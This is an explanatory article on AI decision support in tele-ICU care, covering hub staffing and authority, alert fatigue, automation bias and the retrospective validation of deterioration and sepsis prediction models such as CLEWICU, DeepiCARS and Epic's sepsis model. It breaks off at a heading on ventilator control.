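# AI decision support in tele-ICU and remote critical care: alerts, automated ventilation and human oversight

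## What a tele-ICU is and where software enters the work

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose heart, lungs or other organs may fail within minutes. Each nurse looks after one or two patients, and an intensivist, a doctor specialised in intensive care, ideally directs the treatment. Many hospitals cannot find enough intensivists, especially for night shifts. In a tele-ICU, intensivists and experienced ICU nurses at a remote centre, called the hub, monitor patients in several hospitals over video and data links. They advise or direct the bedside team of nurses, doctors and respiratory therapists. American writers often call this tele-critical care.

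*AACN Tele-critical Care Nursing Practice* (2022), a consensus statement from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, traces the tele-ICU to consultations in the 1970s, when the remote doctor had no access to the patient or the chart. The first published round-the-clock service dates from 2000 and covered ten beds.

### One night at the hub

Cleveland Clinic, an Ohio hospital group, began building its own tele-ICU in 2014 and uses it to cover nights. Udeh, Udeh and colleagues (2018), in *Telemedicine/Virtual ICU*, describe two teams of intensivists, nurse practitioners and ICU nurses who look after almost 300 beds in 11 hospitals, or just under 150 beds per team if divided evenly. Philips, the main US supplier, advertises a similar ratio, claiming that one intensivist and two or three nurses using its eCareManager software can supplement the care of up to 150 beds. Other hubs have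 more nurses per doctor. Ellie Golestanian, an intensivist who works on a service for small Wisconsin hospitals, says in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Some Ascension ICUs Have No In-Person Critical Care Physicians* (2026) that four nurses to one doctor is usual.

If four people share 150 patients and spend five minutes on each, one round takes a little over three hours. Early programmes worked at about that pace. *The effect of telemedicine in critically ill patients* (Wilcox and Adhikari, 2012) describes one in which the hub intensivist reviewed every patient's data at least every four hours, and hourly for the sickest. A patient can deteriorate and die between reviews, so hub staff need software to flag whom to look at next.

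Staffing at the bedside varies far more. *Telemedicine with clinical decision support for critical care* (Mackintosh et al., 2016) describes an academic centre with trainee doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the bedside and a respiratory therapist on duty day and night. Some smaller ICUs that the Ascension hospital group runs around Milwaukee have had no intensivist in the building since May 2026. They rely instead on hospitalists, general hospital doctors who may lack the training for some urgent procedures. Ascension answers that emergency protocols and on-site clinicians cover such cases. *Doctor says prioritizing profits is behind tele-ICU boom* (McHugh, 2026) reports the view of Keith Corl, an intensivist who has worked in a tele-ICU, that hospitals in towns and cities now use a doctor on a screen to replace the clinician who used to be there at night. Philips markets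 its programme as a supplement to the bedside team, not a replacement.

The dispute is about physical tasks that require someone at the bedside. Remote staff can zoom a camera in on a monitor but cannot adjust a ventilator (Advisory Board, 2020). They also cannot pass a breathing tube into the windpipe or place a line in a central vein. Golestanian's service therefore checks that someone on site can do these things before it takes on a hospital. If the bedside team can intubate a patient but cannot manage the ventilator, the hub helps arrange a transfer.

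A hub can also run short of staff when emergencies overlap. One of the nursing association's illustrative cases involves three emergencies within 30 minutes. The first began with a low-oxygen alert for a patient who had come off a ventilator that day. The hub intensivist checked the patient by camera, decided that the breathing tube had to go back in and called an emergency, and the hospital's own intensivist came to reinsert it. Meanwhile, a patient in another ICU of the same hospital went into cardiac arrest, and the hub intensivist ran that resuscitation by video. Then a third patient began to struggle for breath. Both intensivists were busy, so a hub nurse led the response until the hub intensivist was free.

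What the hub may do without asking depends on the patient. *Managed Critical Care* (2023), an analysis of records from US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, distinguishes three levels of authority, which the bedside doctor assigns:

- Emergency only: the hub acts on its own in an event such as a cardiac arrest and otherwise has to consult the bedside team.
- Emergency and best practices: the hub may also order measures that the hospital or a guideline prescribes for a given illness.
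- Full authority: the hub may treat the patient without consulting first.

Hospitals interpret these levels differently, so hub staff might be able to act at once for a patient in one hospital but have to telephone first for the same patient in another. Of the 82,049 patients with a recorded level, 85% kept it throughout their stay. Consulting doctors granted the wider levels more readily than the doctors in charge of the patient, though the records don't include their reasons. In a study from the 2000s that Udeh and colleagues cite, bedside doctors chose minimal delegation for two-thirds of patients. An intensivist who receives an alert about one of those patients may know what to do but still need someone else's agreement.

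Hubs also differ in when they take part in care. Under continuous monitoring, the hub follows patient data for an agreed period, such as all day or only at night, and contacts the bedside team unprompted. In scheduled rounds, an intensivist joins the bedside team by video at fixed times to go through the patients. In consultation on request, the bedside team contacts the hub. The nursing association gives the example of a patient who arrived in cardiac arrest at a small hospital on an Alaskan island. The nurse there called the hub, but its intensivist was occupied with another resuscitation, so a hub nurse coached the team through the drugs and next steps. After four hours the patient was stable enough to be flown out. ICU Management & Practice (2026), a trade journal, uses the term tele-ICU for all of these arrangements.

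That breadth makes the evidence harder to interpret. Spies and Ranzani (2025) note in *Telemedicine in critical care* that some programmes have only a video link, while others have the full record, live monitor traces and automated alerts. Alert software needs a stream of data and a person on duty to receive its output. A study of daily video rounds can show whether expert advice helps, but it is weak evidence about alerts.

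### From the bedside to the hub's screen

In another of the nursing association's cases, a patient may have an infection, and the data come from three places. Sensors on the patient's body send heart rate and breathing rate to the bedside monitor, which passes them over the hospital network. The laboratory tests a blood sample, and the white-cell count appears in the electronic record. The chest X-ray goes to the hospital's image archive, and the radiologist's report goes into the record.

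The hub's software must combine all this. eCareManager reads the hospital's record through HL-7, a standard format for messages between medical computer systems. Philips' *eICUプログラム*, a description for Japanese hospitals, also lists bedside monitors, ventilators and departmental systems as inputs. The hub's screen shows each patient as an entry in a list, from which staff can open the chart and the camera.

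In the infection case, software flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a hub nurse found the notification while reviewing the chart. She checked it against the patient's data, which showed a high white-cell count, fast pulse and breathing, and shadows on the X-ray. An agreed protocol let her order a lactate test herself, but she had to ask the bedside team about an order for blood cultures. The lactate came back at 4.8 mmol/L, more than twice the usual upper limit of normal and a sign that the tissues may be short of oxygen. She declared a sepsis emergency and worked with the bedside team on antibiotics and fluids.

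Data can lose something on the way. A laboratory value exists only if somebody drew blood, and an X-ray may be hours old by the time the hub opens it. Vital signs arrive quickly but often in summary. In one programme that Wilcox and Adhikari describe, hub staff followed five-minute medians on an electronic flow sheet. A median is the middle value, so a fall in oxygen that lasts two minutes out of the five hardly moves it. The bedside monitor would sound while the flow sheet looked normal. (Staff at that hub also stepped in when bedside clinicians were slow to answer alarms in the room, which partly closes the gap.)

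### Five steps of automation

Software can take over varying amounts of the work between a measurement and a treatment. The example of a patient whose blood oxygen is falling illustrates the differences.

The simplest device is the fixed-limit alarm. A nurse sets a limit, say an oxygen saturation of 90%, and the monitor sounds when the reading drops below it, whether the patient's lungs are failing or the probe has slipped off a finger. The staff choose the limit, go to the bed, find the cause and treat it. They also have to keep the alarm switched on. In one of the nursing association's cases, a hub nurse followed up an alert about a downward oxygen trend, opened the camera and found that the bedside alarms were off without the bedside nurse's knowledge.

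That trend alert belongs to the next level up, rule-based alerts. These combine several values, or compare a value with its own past, using conditions written by experts. Philips says its Smart Alerts sample vital signs, drugs and laboratory results, take account of the patient's baseline, and send a prompt when a change meets set criteria. For the patient with falling oxygen, a rule might require a drop from baseline together with faster breathing. The hub nurse reads the chart, looks at the patient and decides whether to call. Because people wrote the rule, she can check which conditions the patient met. This technology is old by the standards of medical AI, but it is still spreading. Hospitals were using an ancestor of eCareManager, with software called Sentry Alerts, by 2004. In a press release, hellocare (2026), a company whose room cameras and software work with eCareManager, announced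 an installation covering 127 ICU beds and 17 mobile emergency-department carts at West Tennessee Healthcare.

Learned prediction replaces the written rule with a statistical model. Developers run a program on the records of many past patients to find combinations of values that tended to precede an event. The model then estimates the probability of that event for a new patient, such as a 30% chance of needing a ventilator within eight hours. People still decide how high the probability must be to trigger an alert. Clinicians then have to work out what is wrong, because a risk score is not a diagnosis, and they may have no readable rule to check it against. CLEWICU, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2021, uses this approach to predict failing blood pressure and circulation in ICU patients. Philips says its eICU program also has predictive algorithms, drawn from the company's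 own patient database.

A pilot in Dubai applies AI to video instead of charts. In *Dubai tests Virtual ICU to improve care for critical patients*, Dayanand describes cameras over ten beds at Al Jalila Children's Hospital that track movement, faces and skin colour. According to Dubai Health, which runs the pilot, the system alerts the nursing station to signs of discomfort or dangerous movement, and a command centre in Washington DC monitors the same beds. Dubai Health planned to go live in December 2025 and to study the effects afterwards. The system detects distress that is already visible, so a nurse doesn't have to be watching when it appears but still has to go and check on the patient.

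In a treatment recommendation, the software proposes an action, such as raising the oxygen in the ventilator's gas from 40% to 50%, and a clinician accepts, changes or rejects it. In a tele-ICU this can take two people, since the hub intensivist may agree with the advice but a therapist at the bedside has to make the change. Either can stop a bad recommendation if they look at the patient as well as the message.

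In closed-loop ventilation, the ventilator measures the patient's response and adjusts its own settings within set limits. Staff choose which patients are suitable, set the target and the limits, and take over when the machine performs poorly. The control loop runs inside the ventilator and doesn't need a tele-ICU hub. Remote staff can see that a setting has changed, but they generally have to ask someone in the room to undo it.

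The effect of a slipped probe depends on how the software uses the false reading. If it sounds a simple alarm, a nurse has to walk to the bed. If it makes a recommendation, a doctor has to consider it and may give a wrong order. In a closed loop, the machine can raise the patient's oxygen before anybody has looked, unless its designers have built in a check on the signal.

Some of the AI in a tele-ICU does none of these things. Cloudphysician, an Indian company founded in 2017, connects hospitals without ICU specialists to its own staff. NITI Aayog's *Tele-ICU Technology Revolutionizes Critical Care Access Across India* (2025), a promotional profile from the Indian government's policy institute, lists four AI tools at RADAR, the company's command centre. One helps to write notes, another digitises paper records, a third takes dictation, and the fourth uses computer vision and supposedly makes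 nursing 30% more efficient. Digitising records matters because an alert cannot use a value that exists only on paper. The profile credits the company with more than 130,000 patients, but its numbers need caution because it puts the number of hospitals at 480 in one place and 280 in another.

### How many ICU beds a hub covers

Tele-ICU coverage in the United States is reported as either 18%, which is the share of hospitals, or nearly a third, which is the share of ICU beds. Both figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey for 2018, which Ofoma, Maddox and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Characteristics of U.S. Acute Care Hospitals That Have Implemented Telemedicine Critical Care*. Of 4,396 hospitals, 788 (17.9%) reported a tele-ICU service. These hospitals were larger on average than the rest and held 27,624 of the 98,610 ICU beds, or 28%, which the paper rounds up to nearly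 one third.

Later writers have confused the hospital and bed figures. Spies and Ranzani give 18% of ICU beds "as of 2018", but the paper they cite is from 2014. McHugh gives 18% as the current share of beds and names no source. Most likely somebody copied the hospital figure as a bed figure. Golestanian's estimate of up to one bed in five may have the same origin, though this is a guess. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, gives both figures correctly.

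| Share | What it counts | Year | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | US ICU beds | 2010 | Udeh and colleagues |
| 17.9% | All hospitals that answered the survey | 2018 | Ofoma and colleagues |
| 24% | Answering hospitals with at least one ICU bed | 2018 | Ofoma and colleagues |
| 26.8% | 2,816 hospitals with ICUs | 2018 | American Association of Critical-Care Nurses |
| 28% | ICU beds in answering hospitals | 2018 | Ofoma and colleagues |

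The 26.8% is probably the "one in four" hospitals of a news report by HealthDay (2020), again from the 2018 survey.

The figure to use for beds is 28%, with some reservations. Ofoma and colleagues counted every ICU bed in a hospital that had the service, although the hub may cover only some of them. The survey question used the term "eICU", a Philips brand name, so hospitals with a rival system may have answered no. Nearly three in ten hospitals did not answer. The question also did not separate continuous monitoring from video calls on request, or ask about predictive software, so the share of beds where a hub uses AI alerts could be much smaller. Coverage has probably grown since the COVID-19 pandemic, but a count from 2018 cannot show by how much.

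Tele-ICUs have not spread mainly to the places with the fewest specialists. After adjusting for other differences, Ofoma and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small, remote hospitals designated by Medicare, had about half the odds of having a tele-ICU. Cost is one likely reason. Udeh and colleagues cite first-year costs of $50,000 to $100,000 per bed.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

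Alert fatigue means that staff respond to alerts more slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action. Suppose that a hub covers 150 beds and each patient sets off one alert every three hours. That makes 50 alerts an hour, or nearly one a minute. If one alert in ten precedes a real deterioration, the hub nurses open nine charts unnecessarily for each one that matters, and they reasonably learn to open the next one with less urgency. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are followed by the predicted event, and it largely determines how much attention an alert deserves. In a tele-ICU, alert fatigue can affect both the hub staff and the bedside team. The hub can spare the bedside team by checking alerts and passing on only the serious ones. If it passes on every alert, it adds telephone calls to the many alarms already sounding at the bedside.

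Automation bias is trusting a machine too much, either by following its wrong advice or by missing a problem because it did not flag it. A doctor makes the first error by accepting a recommended ventilator setting that the X-ray plainly contradicts. A hub nurse can make the second by leaving a chart unopened all night because the patient is at the bottom of the risk list. The second error is harder to notice because it involves no action, and remote staff seem especially exposed to it. They cannot walk past the bed and notice that somebody looks grey, and they use the software's ranking to decide which patients to look at. Reducing alert fatigue, in which staff trust alerts too little, can also make automation bias more harmful. If a hospital raises the threshold for alerts to spare its nurses, more sick patients will go unflagged, and a nurse who trusts the list will reach them last.

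## Alert and imaging models tested on past patient records

Before any nurse sees a model's output, developers can run the model on the stored records of past patients and compare its warnings with what happened next. A hospital can use the results to estimate how many alerts the model will raise and how many sick patients it will miss. These tests are inexpensive and put nobody at risk, so they are usually the first evidence about a model and often the only evidence.

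### From old records to a risk score

Philips's Hemodynamic Stability Index, which warns that a patient's circulation is about to need support, was developed in the usual way. *Early prediction of hemodynamic interventions in the intensive care unit* (Rahman, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Philips and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it. They started with 3.3 million patient encounters in 364 American ICUs, from a database that Philips compiles from its tele-ICU customers. They then excluded hospitals that did not chart infusions and ventilation reliably, and patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, which left 292,856 encounters from 54 ICUs. The model therefore learned from hospitals with good records, but a tele-ICU hub may also cover hospitals whose records are less reliable.

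The software uses 33 routine measurements, including vital signs, laboratory results and ventilator settings. It uses a heart rate reading for up to two hours and a laboratory result for up to 26 hours. After that, it mostly substitutes the average for ICU patients, so it may treat a patient who has had no blood tests for two days as having average results.

To let a computer identify failing circulation from a chart, the team defined it by treatment: a drug that raises blood pressure (a vasopressor) or strengthens the heartbeat (an inotrope), a large volume of fluid such as 700 ml in an hour, or a substantial blood transfusion. The training data contained the last measurements from an hour before treatment for patients who received one of these, and measurements from one random moment for everyone else. The algorithm learned a risk curve for each variable, and the score adds the curves together.

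At a given alert threshold, sensitivity is the share of real events that the index flags, and specificity is the share of non-events that it does not flag. In records held back from training, the index flagged 55% of the treatments at 90% specificity and 43% at 95% specificity.

Researchers often summarise a model's performance across all possible thresholds in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The index had an AUROC of 0.82 with all its inputs and 0.72 with only age, heart rate and blood pressure. A small hospital that draws blood less often would get an AUROC between the two.

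The last step is external validation, a test on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Rahman and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of ICU stays at one Boston hospital, for this test. The AUROC was 0.90 for vasopressors and inotropes alone, close to the 0.88 for vasopressors in the original data.

Developers also choose a prediction window, the period after an alert in which the event must happen for the alert to count as correct. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the window for a model that uses second-by-second vital signs from an ICU in Guangzhou. When they lengthened the window from one hour to five, the PPV on MIMIC-III fell from 73% to 54% and sensitivity fell from 33% to 22%. Some of the team work for Mindray, which makes patient monitors.

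Their event label also differs from the Philips one because it uses physiological criteria and clinicians reviewed the events. The team then converted the model into if-then rules, had clinicians vet them, and kept 180. As with the older rule-based systems, a nurse can read the rule behind an alert. On MIMIC-III, the rules balanced sensitivity and PPV better than the original model did.

### Why most CLEWICU alerts are false

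CLEWICU predicts whether an ICU patient will need a vasopressor or an inotrope within the next eight hours. Its maker, CLEW Medical, tested it for a clearance that the FDA (2024) granted, using past records of 6,534 patient stays from the University of Massachusetts (UMass) and 5,069 from MIMIC-III. The company fed in the records in time order, so each prediction used only the data available at that moment.

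The published summary gives sensitivity, specificity and PPV but not how common the events were. That rate, written p, follows from the other three:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The UMass figures give an event rate (p) of 1.5%, or about 15 per 1,000 predictions. The model catches 9 of those 15 events (63%) and misses 6. It also raises false alerts for 69 of the 985 non-events (7%), so 9 of its 78 alerts are correct.

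| | UMass | MIMIC-III | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 63% | 69% | 60% |
| Specificity | 93% | 87% | none set |
| PPV | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Events per 1,000 predictions (calculated) | 15 | 20 | |
| Events caught | 9 | 14 | |
| Events missed | 6 | 6 | |
| False alerts | 69 | 127 | |

Even with a specificity of 93%, false alerts far outnumber correct ones because there are about 65 non-events for every event. If 10% of predictions preceded an event, the same model would have a PPV of 50%. On the MIMIC-III data, the model caught a larger share of events but produced nearly twice as many false alerts.

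These 1,000 predictions are almost certainly not 1,000 patients. CLEW does not define in the summary what counts as one prediction. However, Rahman and colleagues found that 38% of the ICU stays they selected from MIMIC-III included a vasopressor or inotrope. A rate of 2% in the same database makes sense only if CLEW counted stretches of time, many of them per patient. (CLEW may also have counted whole events for sensitivity and stretches of time for specificity, in which case the table is only approximate.)

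Anyone planning staffing needs that definition. If each prediction covers one hour, 1,000 predictions cover about 42 patient-days, and 78 alerts come to nearly two per patient per day, or about 12 an hour at a hub with 150 beds. If each prediction covers 15 minutes and every alert counts separately, the same hub gets about 47 alerts an hour.

Earlier tests of CLEWICU found different positive predictive values (PPVs), the share of alerts that were correct. FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020), issued for emergency use in the pandemic, reports a test at WakeMed, a North Carolina hospital group that had supplied no training data. The PPV was 18.5% for vasopressor alerts and 4.7% for intubation alerts, so about 20 of every 21 intubation alerts were false. The summary for the first full clearance in 2021, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, gives a PPV of 22.3% for the circulation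 model, again at WakeMed. Correct alerts came a median of three hours before the event.

CLEW cut the model's inputs from 80 to 50 and retrained it before the later tests. It also ran those tests at other hospitals, where events may have been rarer, so the fall from 22% to 12% or 10% does not prove that the software got worse.

The 2024 clearance also extended CLEWICU from ICUs to emergency departments, step-down units and other critical care areas. CLEW argued that the server, installation and staff training would be much the same, but these are unrelated to how often patients deteriorate. The PPV of the Philips index fell from 53% to 15% in step-down units, because fewer patients needed treatment and those who did had looked healthier beforehand. CLEWICU's PPV may fall less, but CLEW reported no separate result for step-down units.

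CLEWICU also labels some patients as low risk. The acceptance limit for this label is a specificity of 90%, which allows it to be wrongly applied to up to one in ten cases that are not low risk. These errors could matter more than false alerts when a hub nurse is deciding which charts not to open.

### Learned notifications against tele-ICU alerts

*Application of machine learning models to biomedical and information system signals* (Lilly, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison for a hub. It compared how well three kinds of signal predicted that a patient would need a breathing tube or a vasopressor: machine learning notifications, alerts from a tele-ICU system, and alarms from bedside monitors. The machine learning notifications produced one-fiftieth of the alarm burden of the tele-ICU alerts, which produced about a tenth of the burden of the bedside alarms. In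 the earlier example of a hub receiving 50 alerts an hour, that reduction would leave one alert an hour.

The notifications came from CLEW's software. In a trade report, Barbella (2024) says that physicians on CLEW's advisory board and data scientists supported the study. Barbella names two doctors, Craig Lilly and David Kirk, as its leaders. They work at UMass and WakeMed, the health systems whose records CLEW had used to train and test its models. Lilly and colleagues found similar performance at an independent academic centre and in patients with COVID-19, but a comparison by people with no link to the company would carry more weight.

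Their main measure, accuracy, is the share of all classifications that are correct. It was 0.87–0.94 for the learned notifications, 0.28–0.53 for the tele-ICU alerts and 0.019–0.028 for the bedside alarms. When events are rare, though, a system can achieve high accuracy largely by raising few alerts. On the UMass figures in the table above, CLEWICU is right about 925 times in 1,000, an accuracy of 0.93. A program that never raised an alert would be right 985 times but would miss every event.

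The bedside monitors' accuracy of about 2% is also odd because a monitor that is silent for most of the day should be correct for most of the day. Barbella reports that 147 of 150 alarms per patient-day were false, so 2% were true, which almost matches the accuracy figure. The calculation therefore probably counts little or none of the time when monitors were correctly silent, perhaps because they rarely stay silent for several hours at a stretch. The comparison also understates how useful monitors are, because an alarm that leads a nurse to reconnect an oxygen tube counts as false if nobody intubated the patient.

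The F-score is a fairer summary because it combines sensitivity and PPV and ignores cases where a system correctly gave no alert. On this measure, the models' notifications scored more than five times as high as the tele-ICU alerts. Barbella's trade report describes this as "five times more accurate", but accuracy differed by a factor of roughly two to three. The trade report also calls the models FDA-cleared while describing predictions of both respiratory failure and unstable circulation, but the 2021 and 2024 clearances cover only circulation and the low-risk label.

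The reduction in alerts is large enough that a less favourable analysis would probably still show one. The reduction would be smaller in a working hub, by an amount that depends on which alerts the hub has already switched off.

### Predicting cardiac arrest

DeepiCARS, from the South Korean company VUNO, predicts cardiac arrest in ICU patients within the next 12 hours. It recalculates a score from 0 to 100 whenever a new vital sign or laboratory value arrives. The Korean regulator has approved it. Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, tested the unchanged product in ordinary ICUs. Two of the five authors work for VUNO.

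The "confirmatory trial" compared the stored records of 107 patients who had an arrest with those of 107 similar patients who did not, and did not affect anyone's care. The model's AUROC was 0.94. The more useful test used 30,487 ICU admissions at another Korean hospital, where the AUROC was 0.96.

Gim and colleagues also measured alarm burden. They divided each stay into eight-hour blocks, about the length of a nursing shift, and counted one alarm for any block in which the score crossed the threshold. They set the DeepiCARS threshold to give the same burden as a score of 11 or more on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. Both produced about 0.34 alarms per bed per day, or about 50 a day at a hub with 150 beds. DeepiCARS flagged 80% of the time points in the 12 hours before an arrest, compared with 50% for SOFA. This is a much better test than AUROC alone because it compares the two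 scores at the same alarm rate, and alarms tire staff.

The PPV at that threshold was 33% in the main analysis, which excluded predictions made more than 12 hours before the arrest in patients who went on to have one. When Gim and colleagues counted those earlier predictions as non-events, the PPV fell to 13%, because scores often rose long before the arrest and first crossed the threshold a median of 81 hours ahead. The score reflected how ill patients were but gave little indication of when they would arrest. The 13% figure is therefore more realistic for staff who take an alert to mean an arrest within 12 hours.

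The AUROC also depended on how an arrest was defined. At the external hospital, 77% of the events were deaths without cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Some followed a decision to withdraw treatment, but the records did not show which ones. The AUROC was 0.98 for deaths without CPR and 0.87 for arrests in which staff attempted it. The second figure, which is still well above SOFA's 0.74, matters more because that group contains the emergencies that a warning might prevent.

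### How often to predict, and when to stay silent

Two settings outside the model strongly affect alert burden. One is how often the software makes a prediction, since each prediction is another chance to cross the alert threshold. The other is the refractory period, the time after each alert during which the software sends no more alerts about the same patient.

In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) tested a model called P-WIN on past records from a children's hospital in Philadelphia with about 100 intensive care beds. The model predicts CPR, connection to a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline or an unplanned intubation. The team trained it on admissions from 2014 to 2020 and tested it by replaying those from 2021 and 2022. They varied how often the model made predictions (every hour, every two hours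 or every 12 hours) and the length of the refractory period (zero, 12 or 24 hours).

P-WIN made predictions hourly and sent no further alerts for 12 hours after each alert. It warned before 80% of events, a median of ten hours ahead, and produced 0.2 alerts per patient per day, or about ten per 12-hour shift across the unit. The hospital's existing rule-based tool warned before 38% of events at 0.1 alerts per patient per day. At that alert rate, P-WIN warned before 66%.

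A unit can discuss ten alerts a shift at a handover meeting, but the number of alerts per event is still high. At 0.2 alerts per patient-day, the 60,251 patient-days in the replay come to about 12,000 alerts for about 400 events with a warning, or roughly 30 alerts per event.

The more familiar statistics from the same study look far better. There were only 1.6 to 2.4 alerts per true event at selected time points, with one random moment for each child who did not deteriorate. The number was 9.3 when counted by admission in the full replay. Each method is legitimate, but only the count of alerts over time includes every repeated false alert, such as those from a child who sets one off every night for two weeks. The Philips index's PPV of about 50% likewise comes from one selected moment per stable patient, so it is not comparable with CLEWICU's 12%.

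A refractory period can suppress a needed alert without lowering the detection rate in this kind of replay. If an alert arrives at 8 p.m., a nurse finds nothing wrong, and the child worsens at 3 a.m., software with a 12-hour refractory period will not alert again then. The study still counts the event as detected because an alert came within the previous 24 hours.

Duke Health in North Carolina uses the same approach outside the ICU. According to DIHI, Duke's institute for health innovation, a model for step-down units updates its predictions every 20 minutes, pages staff when a patient's risk crosses a threshold, and then pauses further pages about that patient. Duke checked the model's output on live patients throughout 2024 before switching it on in May 2025.

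### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

The best-known failure in external validation involves a sepsis model for ordinary hospital wards. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic records, had already installed the model in hundreds of hospitals when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUROC was 0.63, against 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model caught a third of the cases and had a PPV of 12%.

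CLEWICU had the same PPV at UMass, 12%, but the two models are not equally good. A PPV is hard to interpret without the event rate and the unit of counting. The Michigan figures are consistent with a count by hospital stay, where 7% of stays had the event. CLEWICU reached the same PPV with an event rate of 1.5% and almost twice the sensitivity.

Results from later tests of the first version varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 15% within a six-hour window in two Texas emergency departments. The median lead time was zero minutes, so about half the alerts came no earlier than the onset of sepsis.

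Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the old model applied the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas the new one trains on each hospital's own records and uses a newer definition of sepsis. The change seems to have helped, as *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The PPV was still low, the alert burden was high and results varied between institutions, so the study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and silence repeated alerts.

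The 2021 result and the average across studies are both out of date as assessments of Epic's current product. TechTarget reports a review of 22 external validations of Epic's tools, published up to August 2025, with a mean AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis and 0.79 for the company's general deterioration index. The 2021 study still serves as a warning about vendors' figures, which turned out to be a poor guide to performance at a particular hospital.

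### Chest X-rays

Imaging software, by contrast, looks for something already present. Its two most important uses in intensive care are detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and checking the position of the breathing tube. In a pneumothorax, air escapes into the chest and can stop the circulation if nobody drains it. The tip of the breathing tube should sit a few centimetres above the point where the windpipe divides. If it slips too far down, it usually enters the right lung and leaves the left without air.

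To detect a collapsed lung, developers train a neural network on stored X-rays that radiologists have labelled. The network estimates the probability of a collapsed lung, and the software can use this to move the image up the radiologist's list or send a message to the hub. To check the position of a breathing tube, the network locates the tube's tip and the point where the windpipe divides, and the software measures the distance between them. An intensivist at the hub can check either result on the image within seconds, whereas a forecast of cardiac arrest is much harder to check.

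The base-rate problem remains. If 2% of a unit's X-rays show a collapsed lung, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find 18 of the 20 cases in 1,000 images and raise 49 false alerts, a PPV of 27%. Developers often test on collections with a much larger share of abnormal images, so the PPV they report is far higher than the tool would achieve in a working ICU.

A collapsed lung is also harder to see on ICU X-rays. Patients usually lie on their backs, so the escaped air collects at the front of the chest, where it may leave no clear edge on the image. Lines, electrodes and skin folds add false edges. Many stored images labelled as showing a collapsed lung come from patients who already have a chest drain, and a network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapse. It would then score well on stored images but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.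 A useful external test therefore uses portable X-rays from ICUs and reports separate results for patients without a drain.

### What stored records cannot show

Good care can make a deterioration model's correct warning look false, a problem the X-ray tools mostly avoid. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is drifting down and the model raises an alert in the replay. In the real ICU, a nurse noticed the same drift and gave a little fluid, and the patient recovered without a vasopressor. The record contains no event, so the alert counts as an error. Some unknown share of the false alerts in all these studies must be of this kind. The problem grows once a model is in use, because successful alerts lead staff to prevent the events that would have confirmed them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a replay cannot reproduce this feedback.

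The labels also reflect clinicians' decisions. Two doctors may start a vasopressor at different blood pressures, so a model trained on one doctor's patients partly learns that doctor's habits. A model can also pick up signs of staff concern, because worried nurses measure more often and worried doctors order more tests. Rahman and colleagues found that giving their model information about which values were missing improved its score, but they left it out so that the model would learn from the patient's body rather than the staff's behaviour. DeepiCARS does include the timing of measurements, and more than half of P-WIN's 550 inputs concern drugs that clinicians have given.

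These clues are informative and may help hub staff who have not heard about the concern at the bedside. They are less useful to the bedside team, because an alert that depends on a nurse's worry gives that nurse no new information. The alert may also arrive late or not at all when staff have failed to notice a problem, which is when a warning would help most.

External validation is also less varied than it appears. The external tests of CLEW and of the models from Rahman's and Wang's teams all used MIMIC-III, so all three drew on patients admitted to the same Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Even so, events occurred in 38% of the stays Rahman's team selected and 23% of Wang's patients, while CLEW's figures imply a rate of 2% of predictions. Each team defined events and sampled time differently, so nobody can rank the three models from these results.

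Performance can also drift after the test, as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. CLEWICU's first emergency authorisation was for use during the COVID-19 pandemic, although its training and test data contained no patients with the disease. The later COVID-19 results from Lilly and colleagues were reassuring. Changes in the law can also cause drift. South Korea introduced rules on life-sustaining treatment in 2018, in the middle of the period that Gim and colleagues studied. Such rules can change which dying patients receive CPR, and therefore which patients are labelled as having an event, even when their physiology is the same. A single test on past records cannot detect later drift, so hospitals need to keep measuring performance. Lam, Lu and Shashikumar (2024) did this with a model for respiratory failure in ICU patients, as described in *Development, deployment, and continuous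 monitoring of a machine learning model*.

Missing data can do similar damage much faster. According to the FDA fact sheet, CLEWICU's performance drops notably when inputs are unavailable, and the software may miss sudden events such as a blood clot in the lung because it works from developing trends.

Even a perfect test on past records cannot show how staff would respond to an alert. In UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU*, a doctor at the Colorado hospital group, which adapted Epic's models to its own patients, calls building a sepsis algorithm "negligible work" because it does not change care by itself. In a tele-ICU, an alert helps only if the hub nurse opens the chart and someone at the bedside agrees to act. Even then, the earlier treatment has to be better than what the patient would have received an hour later, which the records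 in these studies cannot show.

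## Ventilator control tested before it reaches patients

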